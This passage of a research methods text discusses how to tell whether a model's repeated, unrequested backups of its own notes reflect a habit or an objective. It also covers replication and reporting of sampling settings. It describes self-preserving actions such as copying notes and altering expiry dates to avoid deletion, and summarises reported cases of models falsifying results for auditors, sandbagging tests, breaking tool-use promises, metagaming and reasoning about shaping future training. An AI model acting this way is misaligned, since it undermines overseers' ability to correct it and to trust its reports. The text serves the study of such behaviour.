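| Change to the task | If copying is a habit | If the objective is to keep the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the temperature | The rate may hold or change | The rate may hold or change |
| Reword or translate the prompt | The rate may change sharply | The rate should stay similar |
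| Remove the threat to the notes | Copying continues | Copying becomes rarer |
| Make copying useless but let a changed expiry date save the notes | Copying continues | The model changes the date instead |
| Threaten the user's spreadsheet instead of the notes | The model copies whichever file it is about to edit | The model leaves its notes alone |

A temperature sweep is worth doing because it shows whether the behaviour depends on one temperature setting. It can't distinguish a habit from an objective, because a strong habit can persist at much higher temperatures, and an agent with an objective may pursue it less reliably when a higher temperature causes more errors in its commands.

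If a model backs up the notes because it has an objective of protecting them, it should do so in French as well as in English, since the notes are at the same risk in both. Many habits, however, change with the language. When Zheng and colleagues asked for a coin toss, Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always answered tails in English, Chinese and Spanish but mostly heads in French. Kimi K2.5 gave a good spread of integers in English but a single integer in every Chinese run. A backup rate that fell sharply when the prompt was translated would therefore be evidence against an objective, provided the model does the rest of the task equally well in both languages. A steady rate would be weaker evidence for one, because a habit can also persist across languages, as when Claude gave a single integer in every English run and in every Chinese run.

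According to the folder's instructions in the fourth row of the table, a cleanup program deletes old notes and any copies, but keeps files whose expiry date is in the future. A habit of copying would not lead the model to change that date. If the model changes it in a third of the runs, but rarely when the date has no effect, then copying the notes and changing the date have little in common except their outcome.

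A negative result is harder to interpret, because the model may not have worked out what the date does. The team can check this in separate runs by asking the model how a user could keep a file in that folder. If the model explains the method when asked but never uses it for its own notes, lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the negative result.

Some part of the prompt may suggest the behaviour directly. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, which describes pre-release tests by the safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that goals stated in the system prompt (the instructions that set up a model's task) significantly influenced how deceptively GPT-5 behaved. The backup prompt contains no such goal, but it gives the model a place to keep notes, which might be enough to suggest that the notes are valuable.

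Removing a cue can also remove the reason for acting. Taking out the cleanup program removes the word "delete" from the folder, but it also removes the risk to the notes. The team can separate these effects by replacing the program with one that deletes only temporary images. If the model still copies its notes just as often, it is probably reacting to the mention of deletion rather than to the danger.

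The team also has to decide whether two runs pursue the same aim, and similar wording is a poor guide. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to widen the range of metaphors by telling models that they were poets known for startling imagery. One measure of the spread of the embeddings rose from 43.7 to 120.2, but the estimated number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. The model that labelled the ideas also failed to classify many more of the reworded replies than of the originals, so the true change in the number of ideas is uncertain, but the two measures clearly capture different things.

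For the backups, a scorer could read the list of actions in each run, with the model's explanations hidden, and record what those actions would have achieved. Copying the notes, changing the expiry date and asking the user not to delete the file would then count as the same outcome. If the scorer saw the explanations, a run in which the model wrote "I'll protect my notes" and then copied a spreadsheet might be wrongly grouped with these. The explanations are still worth recording separately.

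### Whether a stable habit is already an objective

Someone could object that these tests are meant to detect something that doesn't exist, since nobody can inspect a model and find an objective stored apart from its tendencies to act. If a model protects its notes in English and French, at high and low temperatures, and in every office task anyone has tried, that stable pattern may be all that "objective" can mean for such a system. People also attribute objectives to one another mainly from behaviour.

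This view has much in its favour because it ties the claim to things researchers can measure and does not require proof of an inner state, which no experiment could provide. A reliable tendency to make unrequested copies matters to anyone deciding whether to let the model manage files, regardless of what the tendency is called.

It doesn't make the tests unnecessary, though, because either an action or an outcome can be stable. Llama-3.3-70B's green coats are a stable action. If a model kept its notes by changing an expiry date in one folder and copying a file in another, that would be a stable outcome reached by different actions. Even if an objective is only a pattern of behaviour, these two patterns lead to different predictions. Blocking the copy command will stop a habit of copying, but a model with the objective of keeping its notes may find another way to keep them.

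On this view, having an objective is also a matter of degree, and a claim that a model has one includes the range of situations in which the pattern holds. "The model preserves its notes in 12 of 15 office tasks, by four different methods" is more informative than "the model wants to preserve its notes", and another team can check it.

Instances can have the same kind of aim without sharing an objective. If each instance protects its own notes, the instances are like 100 diners who each want their own lunch. They have no common outcome that they would all work towards, and one instance's success does nothing for the others. The original experiment doesn't show whether the instances have a shared objective or only similar aims, because each instance has access only to its own notes.

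To find out, the team could put notes from another run in the folder and let the instance save only one set. Instances that always save their own notes have matching aims that can conflict. Instances that save whichever set is more useful for the task behave more as if they had a common aim, although that might just be the aim of finishing the user's work. The distinction matters when many copies of a model operate in the same company, because instances with a common aim could help one another without exchanging messages.

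### What published studies support

Libert and colleagues ran their insider-trading experiment hundreds of times at every temperature, so neither luck nor the choice of setting explains why Mistral Small 3.2 made the illegal trade more often than not. This supports the claim that the model usually makes the trade in that scenario. To show that it was pursuing profit, the experimenters would need a version in which the illegal trade loses money or a legal trade earns just as much. DeepSeek V3.1's results are already evidence against a stable aim. Harmless changes such as new company names shifted its rate of illegal trading even more than temperature did, and a company's name doesn't affect whether the trade is profitable.

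In Kozachek and Srivastava's office simulations, Qwen2.5-7B seems to have responded to a cue in the user's wording. Depending on the paraphrase, all of its runs or none of them included a statement that it needed an instruction. An objective of waiting for orders should not depend on which of several nearly equivalent sentences the user writes. Llama-3.1-8B's boilerplate files are closer to a pure habit, since the model produced the same sort of text whatever the office needed.

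Apollo Research's tests of GPT-5 are evidence of how the model pursues a goal more than of which goals it has. The model broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools, gave auditors falsified measurements, and deliberately did badly on tests to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. It did such things less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Because goals in the system prompt had a significant effect, repeated deception under one such prompt is evidence that GPT-5 will sometimes deceive to pursue a goal it has been given. That is a serious finding, but it does not show that GPT-5 has the goal when nobody supplies it. Testing that would require a comparison with runs that omit the goal statement.

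*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes a more recent case with no supplied goal. While reading transcripts of standard tests for Apollo Research, the researchers noticed a recurring line of thought. GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that its present actions might become training data and so shape later models, and it sometimes took this into account when deciding what to do. The tests did not mention training or future models, and the researchers had not tried to prompt the behaviour.

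This recurrence is more informative than deception under a system prompt that states a goal, because there was no obvious cue for it. It supports the claim that GLM-5.3 can produce this reasoning unprompted, which a few clear cases are enough to establish. Estimating how often it does so would require a fixed set of prompts and a count of transcripts with and without the pattern, because people who read many transcripts remember the striking ones.

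Inferring an objective from the reasoning takes a further step. In the published examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to regard the goals it was protecting as the ones its developers intended. Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. Their best guess is that the pattern grew out of reward-seeking and "metagaming" during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. Metagaming is reasoning about the test itself, such as what the grader will reward.

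Metagaming could also explain why a behaviour recurs in tests. OpenAI found elaborate metagaming in some scenarios by the end of one training process. It describes how a model might correctly recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obeying every instruction. If instances of such a model all obeyed a dangerous instruction, they might well share an objective, but it would be to score well rather than to cause harm. Researchers could check for this by changing what the test appears to reward while keeping the task the same. If the model is metagaming, its behaviour should change to match the apparent reward.

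A model's written reasoning may also have little influence on what it does. *Thought Branches*, a 2025 paper on interpreting such reasoning, makes the case for resampling, the same kind of restart that can reveal a forking token. The backup team could use this method on a run in which the model writes that it should save its notes before someone deletes them:

1. Restart the run 100 times from just after that sentence and count the backups.
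2. Restart it 100 times from just before the sentence, keep the continuations in which the model writes something with a different meaning, and count the backups in those.
3. If the same thought comes back later in a continuation, resample from that point too, so that the second group really does lack it.

Backup rates of 80 percent with the sentence and 30 percent without it would suggest that the stated reason affects the action. Rates of 80 and 78 percent would suggest that the model was going to make the backup anyway. The team would have to repeat the procedure on many runs before drawing a conclusion about the model.

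## How to report sampling settings so that others can replicate

A second team that wants to check the 37 backups can try to reproduce the same 100 transcripts, get about the same backup rate from new runs, or reach the same conclusion under different settings. Each goal requires different information from the first team.

### Three standards of replication

Exact reproduction means getting the same tokens from the same request. It requires the same weights, seeds, serving software and hardware, and a server whose arithmetic does not depend on other people's requests. Coqueret, Llull and colleagues conclude in *Randomness In Large Language Models* (2026) that exact reproduction is generally impossible through a company's API.

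Distributional replication means getting the same recurrence rate, within sampling error, from new runs that use the same settings and fresh seeds. If the first team counts 37 backups in 100 runs, a second set of 100 runs under identical conditions should contain between 24 and 50 about 95 percent of the time. The range is wide because both counts vary by chance, so a second count inside it is only weak evidence that the two rates match. With 1,000 runs each, the two observed rates should usually be within about 4 percentage points of each other. Before comparing, the teams should agree on how large a difference would matter.

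A team can also deliberately change a setting, such as the temperature or provider, to see whether the conclusion still holds. The rate of the behavior may well change, so the conclusion has to be specific enough that new results could contradict it. For example, results at a new temperature could contradict "the model makes unrequested backups in at least one run in ten" but are unlikely to contradict "the model sometimes makes backups".

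Joshi and colleagues draw a similar distinction between bitwise determinism, distributional reproducibility and semantic stability. Semantic stability means that the meaning or outcome stays the same when someone repeats a request or changes it slightly. It describes a model's behaviour, not whether a finding replicates. A model that makes a backup in 37 percent of runs is not semantically stable, but other teams may find the same rate every time they repeat the experiment.

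Distributional replication is best suited to a claim that a behavior recurs, because that claim is about a rate, and rerunning the first team's seeds adds no information about the rate. A claim that the model has an objective must also hold when the settings change, because tests for an objective work by changing the task.

Exact reproduction is still worthwhile when one particular run matters. If the model sent its notes to an outside server in run 58, investigators would want to confirm that the transcript is genuine, then restart the run from different points to find out what led to the transfer. For only 100 runs, the slowdown from deterministic serving is acceptable.

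Saved transcripts provide part of the same benefit with almost no extra effort. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what models say about themselves, treats its saved measurements as the reference for its numbers because the closed models it tested will change. Its protocol and code are the reference for anyone who repeats the study on new models. A second team could use the backup team's transcripts to recount the 37 backups even after the provider had withdrawn the model. The second team could not tell from the transcripts whether the first had left out inconvenient runs, though new runs might reveal this.

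### Evidence from company filings

Coqueret and colleagues write for researchers who use language models to produce data, for example by classifying documents. They had models label the sentiment of corporate filings, then examined how variation in the labels affected regressions that used them. They list sampling, unannounced model updates, numerical rounding and expert routing as causes of variation. They conclude that researchers should treat a model's outputs as draws from a distribution rather than fixed measurements.

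A simplified case shows how varying labels can distort a regression. Suppose that a model labels filing *i* as positive with probability *q*ᵢ, that a company's share returns depend on *q*ᵢ, and that a researcher regresses returns on the labels. Each label equals *q*ᵢ plus a random error, and the errors shrink the estimated slope. If the researcher averages *K* labels per filing, the slope is multiplied on average by:

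Var(q) / [Var(q) + mean of q(1 − q) / K]

If the chance q of a positive label is 95 percent for half the filings and 5 percent for the other half, Var(q) is 0.2025 and the mean of q(1 − q) is 0.0475. With one label per filing, the slope comes out 19 percent too small, even though the model gives each filing its more likely label 95 percent of the time. Averaging five labels per filing reduces the shortfall to 4.5 percent.

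Kim shows that measures based on a single language model run can produce unstable coefficients and spurious significance in archival finance research. Random labelling errors pull a slope towards zero, so they alone do not explain false positives for the labelled variable. But spurious significance can also arise if a researcher tries several runs and reports the most favourable one, or if another variable in the regression picks up an effect that the noisy labels fail to capture.

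Changing the model can matter more than rerunning it. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three leading models score the same work tasks for exposure to AI, using a standard rubric. The average score differed by a factor of 3.6 between models, and agreement was as low as 57 percent. In individual-level regressions, the estimated effect varied by a factor of 2.4. In county-level regressions, it went from significantly negative to positive but not significant. A small change can push an estimate across the significance threshold, so the spread in effect sizes is stronger evidence of instability. If a conclusion depends on which model did the scoring, it has failed to replicate under changed settings, even if each model gives the same scores on every rerun.

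Coqueret and colleagues propose a reporting standard for both articles and replication packages, which contain the data and code behind an article. They also give guidance to authors and to the data editors who check these packages for journals. A recurrence study can similarly report the settings, the rate and its interval in the article, and put the prompts, code and transcripts in the package.

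### Other guidance and where it conflicts

In *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues present GUIDE-LLM, a checklist they developed by polling experts in two rounds. Sixty-eight experts rated 29 candidate items, and 80 then voted on a revised list. The 14 items that won more than two thirds of the votes include the exact model version, date of access, temperature, seed, number of runs, prompts, and whether the model had memory of earlier sessions. Feuerriegel and colleagues acknowledge that the experts and the paper's authors were largely the same people.

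They compare their checklist with TRIPOD-LLM, a medical checklist that covers details such as the patient population and the model's role in patient care. These are essential for a clinical tool but irrelevant to a backup rate. Both checklists include the model's version.

Official guidance is mostly voluntary and mostly about measuring abilities. NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, built on that draft in *Best Practice* (2026), which advises evaluators to document and justify temperature, top-p and top-k, to report reasoning effort and the provider, and to run each test item several times. It excludes agentic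 evaluations and "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The backup experiment is both, although the network notes that many of its practices also apply to agents.

These guides differ on temperature. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) recommends 0.5 or lower for tasks that need strict formatting or high reproducibility, unless there is a reason to go higher. In its two demonstration studies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1.5 lowered Mistral Large's consistency rate from 0.973 to 0.828 in one and from 0.911 to 0.611 in the other. Feuerriegel and colleagues argue that a low temperature is not always preferable, because the right setting depends on the aim of the research.

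Whether to lower the temperature depends on the purpose of the experiment. A researcher who uses a model to classify patents wants the same patent to get the same label, though a consistent label can still be wrong. In the backup experiment, the team is measuring variation between runs, and lowering the temperature could change the rate itself. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* sensibly recommends that researchers who choose a temperature of 0 mainly for reproducibility say so and acknowledge that it may affect the output.

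Two blog posts for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference differ on how much variation science can accept. In *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models*, da Silveira, Vega Centeno Olivera and colleagues call current "probabilistic reliability" unacceptable for scientific research and safety-critical uses. They cite work on self-driving cars and medical imaging, where auditors may need bit-for-bit identical results. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* instead treats models as random systems whose results need statistical analysis.

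The case for error bars is stronger for a recurrence rate, because eliminating every rounding difference would still leave the much larger sampling variation in the backup team's count. The two posts also disagree less than they first appear to, since da Silveira and colleagues want researchers to treat nondeterminism as a variable to manage and accept that variety is useful in creative work.

Guidelines disagree most sharply about transcripts. Transcripts did not get enough votes for the main GUIDE-LLM checklist and are only an optional item. The software-engineering guidelines recommend archiving raw outputs, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to keep full logs. But *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends withholding material that could help someone misuse a model.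 It also recommends keeping some test questions private, because later models may train on published ones.

A recurrence study should publish its transcripts unless they are dangerous, because readers need them to check the count. The backup transcripts are harmless. For a study of weapons questions, the team could give the transcripts to trusted reviewers and publish a hash of each one. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file almost certainly changes the code. Reviewers can use the hashes to confirm that nobody has altered a transcript, but the public still can't judge whether the scoring was right. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), which evaluates situation reports written by models, provides hashes, call times and model names for 264 outputs.

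### What a recurrence study should state

The table combines these recommendations with the problems specific to repeated runs. Each item helps a reader test a different explanation for a surprising rate.

| What to state | What it helps a reader rule out |
|---|---|
| Model identifier, requested and returned, with dates and times | An unannounced model update or a temporary server fault |
| Provider and any intermediary | A different version of the weights, or a setting that never reached the model |
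| Temperature, top-p, top-k and any other truncation rule, including defaults | A difference caused by sampling |
| Reasoning effort and output limits | Less time to reason, or runs that ended too early for a backup |
| Seeds | Duplicate runs, or overlap between two teams' samples |
| Caching | Old replies counted as new runs |
| Serving software, number format and hardware, where known | A rounding error shared by all runs, or hidden default settings |
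| Full prompts, system instructions, tools and starting files | A cue that suggests the behaviour |
| Runs per prompt and the reason for that number | Stopping when the result looked good, or counting reruns as new prompts |
| Exclusions and failed runs | Selective removal of results |
| Scoring rule and scorer | Different definitions of the behaviour |
| Raw transcripts | Scoring mistakes, and problems that nobody anticipated |

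A model identifier is useful only if it refers to one version. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) has an unusually good record of its 1,200 calls to six models, including both the identifier requested and the one returned. For five of the models, the identifiers at least specify a numbered release or a product. For the Mistral model, both identifiers are "mistral-large-latest", a label that the company can move to a newer model at any time, so the only clue to the version is the date of the calls. The record also shows that all the calls took place within about three minutes on 1 September 2026, so readers can tell that the study could not have detected day-to-day changes.

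Output limits matter because they can affect two conditions unequally. In a test for *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, a limit of 32,000 tokens cut off 25 percent of calls with one kind of prompt and 8 percent with another. Raising the limit to 48,000 reduced the overall share to about 1 percent. If a model usually backs up its notes at the end of a task, a tight limit would lower the backup rate without changing the model's tendency to make backups.

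If a model grades the answers, the description of the scoring rule should include that model's version and settings. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 at a temperature of 0 to grade 16 models and Claude Opus 4.8 to grade four others. Opus 4.8 accepts only its default temperature, so the sampling settings probably changed along with the version. Other judges agreed with the original grades on 89 to 94 percent of a 100-answer sample, which the researchers take as evidence that the choice of judge did not matter much.

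That agreement would not be good enough to compare the two backup teams. If scorers disagreed on 6 to 11 percent of runs, always in the same direction, the scoring alone would account for 6 to 11 of the 11 missing backups. More runs would not help, because the error would affect them too. A scorer that misses 5 percent of backups and wrongly counts 10 percent of other runs as backups would measure a true rate of 30 percent as about 36 percent.

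### Settings that the provider fixes or hides

The word "default" in a methods section can mean that the team sent the default value, left the setting out of the request, or never checked. So that readers can repeat the experiment, the report should give the value, where the team learned it, and whether the request included it.

| Situation | Wording for the report |
|---|---|
| The team chose the value | "Temperature 1, sent with every request" |
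| The provider fixes the value and publishes it | "Top-p fixed at 0.95, according to documentation saved on 14 September" |
| The team sent nothing and the provider publishes no default | "Top-k not sent; default unknown" |
| An intermediary may have dropped the setting | "Temperature 1 sent; effect not confirmed" |

*Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* reports that the researchers sent no values for temperature, top-p or seed, and it records the providers' undisclosed defaults as unknown. Recording a setting as unknown is more useful than guessing its value, because a later team that gets a different rate can still consider that setting as a possible explanation.

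A team can also record how the service behaved, for example by sending one open-ended test prompt 50 times before the experiment and 50 times after it, and saving the replies. If a later team sends the same prompt and gets much more uniform replies, the model or its sampling has changed, even if the provider has announced nothing. Some APIs also return a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the server's configuration. The software-engineering guidelines recommend saving it but warn that it changes often, so a new fingerprint does not prove that the model behaves differently.

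### A completed report for the backup experiment

The report below fills in invented details for the first team. Its provider lets users set the temperature but hides some other settings.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Rate of unrequested backups on one prompt under these settings |
| Model | Requested "example-model-2026-08-20"; every response returned the same identifier |
| Dates | 14–18 September 2026, 20 runs a day, spread from 09:00 to 17:00 UTC |
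| Provider | The developer's own API, with no intermediary |
| Temperature | 1, sent with every request; test replies varied more at 1 than at 0 |
| Top-p | Not sent; published default of 1, documentation saved on 14 September |
| Top-k and other truncation | Not sent; defaults unknown |
| Reasoning effort | Off, sent with every request |
| Output limits | 8,000 tokens per request and 40 requests per run; no run reached either limit |
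| Seeds | Not available through this API; all 100 transcripts differ |
| Caching | Provider uses prefix caching; the team's own reply cache was off |
| Server | Software, number format and hardware unknown |
| Prompt and environment | Full prompt, tools, agent code and starting files in the archive; new copy of the folder for each run |
| Memory | None between runs |
| Number of runs | 100, fixed in advance |
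| Exclusions | Three runs failed before the first token and the team restarted them; no others |
| Scoring rule | An unrequested copy of the full notes in another file that still exists when the run ends |
| Scorers | Two people working separately from the action logs; a third decided the two runs on which they disagreed |
| Result | 37 of 100, 95 percent interval 28–47 percent; daily counts 8, 6, 9, 7 and 7 |
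| Transcripts | All 100 published, with the scorers' decisions |

Nobody can reproduce these runs token for token, because the provider offers no seeds and does not disclose its hardware. Another team can still attempt a distributional replication. If it gets a very different rate, the possible causes will include the unknown truncation settings and a change to the server. The team can easily rule out a stored reply or a different definition of a backup.

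The daily counts vary no more than chance would predict. With only 20 runs a day, a severe fault would show up in the counts, but a mild one could easily go unnoticed. The two disputed runs matter little, since the count would be between 35 and 39 however the third person had decided them.

### Judging the second team's 26

Suppose the second team reports 26 backups in 100 runs and gives the same model identifier, prompt and scoring rule, but no temperature. If the two teams' true rates were equal, a gap of at least 11 points would occur about 9 percent of the time, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5 percent level. The second team's 26 is also within the range of 24 to 50 expected from a repeat of the first experiment. But the confidence interval for the difference extends to about 24 points, so the results don't show that the rates are equal.

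The count of 26 is also what the one-token model predicts for a temperature of 0.5. If the true rate at a temperature of 1 were known to be exactly 37 percent, a count of 26 would be about 15 times as probable at 0.5 as at 1. But the 37 percent is an estimate, and if every rate at a temperature of 1 was equally plausible beforehand, the two teams' counts together are only about three times as probable with the second team at 0.5 as with both teams at the same temperature.

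Even that modest advantage depends on the one-token model. If the backup has three equally likely alternatives, the predicted rate at 0.5 is 51 percent, and a count of 26 would be strong evidence against that temperature. If the command is ten tokens long, the predicted rate is 31 percent. A model update or a stricter scorer could also produce 26 backups, so the match with the one-token curve is suggestive at best.

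The second team did not report the temperature it sent. If its records show a temperature of 1, and the setting took effect, then a difference in temperature cannot explain the difference in results. If the other conditions also match, the teams can pool their results into 63 backups in 200 runs, a rate of about 32 percent with an interval of 25 to 38 percent. If the records show 0.5, the second team tested whether the first experiment's conclusion holds at another temperature, rather than repeating the experiment. A conclusion such as "the model makes unrequested backups in at least one run in ten" does hold at 0.5, since the second team's interval is 18 to 35 percent.

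A recorded temperature of 0.5 would show that the settings differed, but not that the difference caused the gap. Before running anything new, the teams should exchange transcripts and score each other's runs. If the first team's scorers find 36 backups in the second team's transcripts, the difference in scoring explains the gap.

If the scores hold up, the second team can test the effect of temperature by running its own setup at 1 and 0.5. It should alternate between the two temperatures at random over the same days, so that any change to the server affects both, and keep everything else constant. By the earlier calculation, about 280 runs at each temperature would usually be enough to detect a gap of 11 points.

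| Rate at 1 | Rate at 0.5 | Most likely explanation for the original gap |
|---|---|---|
| About 37% | About 26% | The second team's lower temperature |
| About 26% | About 11% | Another difference between the teams, although temperature also affects the rate |
| About 37% | About 37% | Chance, or a condition that has since changed |

The middle row uses the same odds rule, which turns a rate of 26 percent at a temperature of 1 into 11 percent at 0.5. Without the runs at a temperature of 1, the second team could mistake a rate of 26 percent at 0.5 for proof that temperature was responsible, even though its set-up might give 26 percent at both temperatures.
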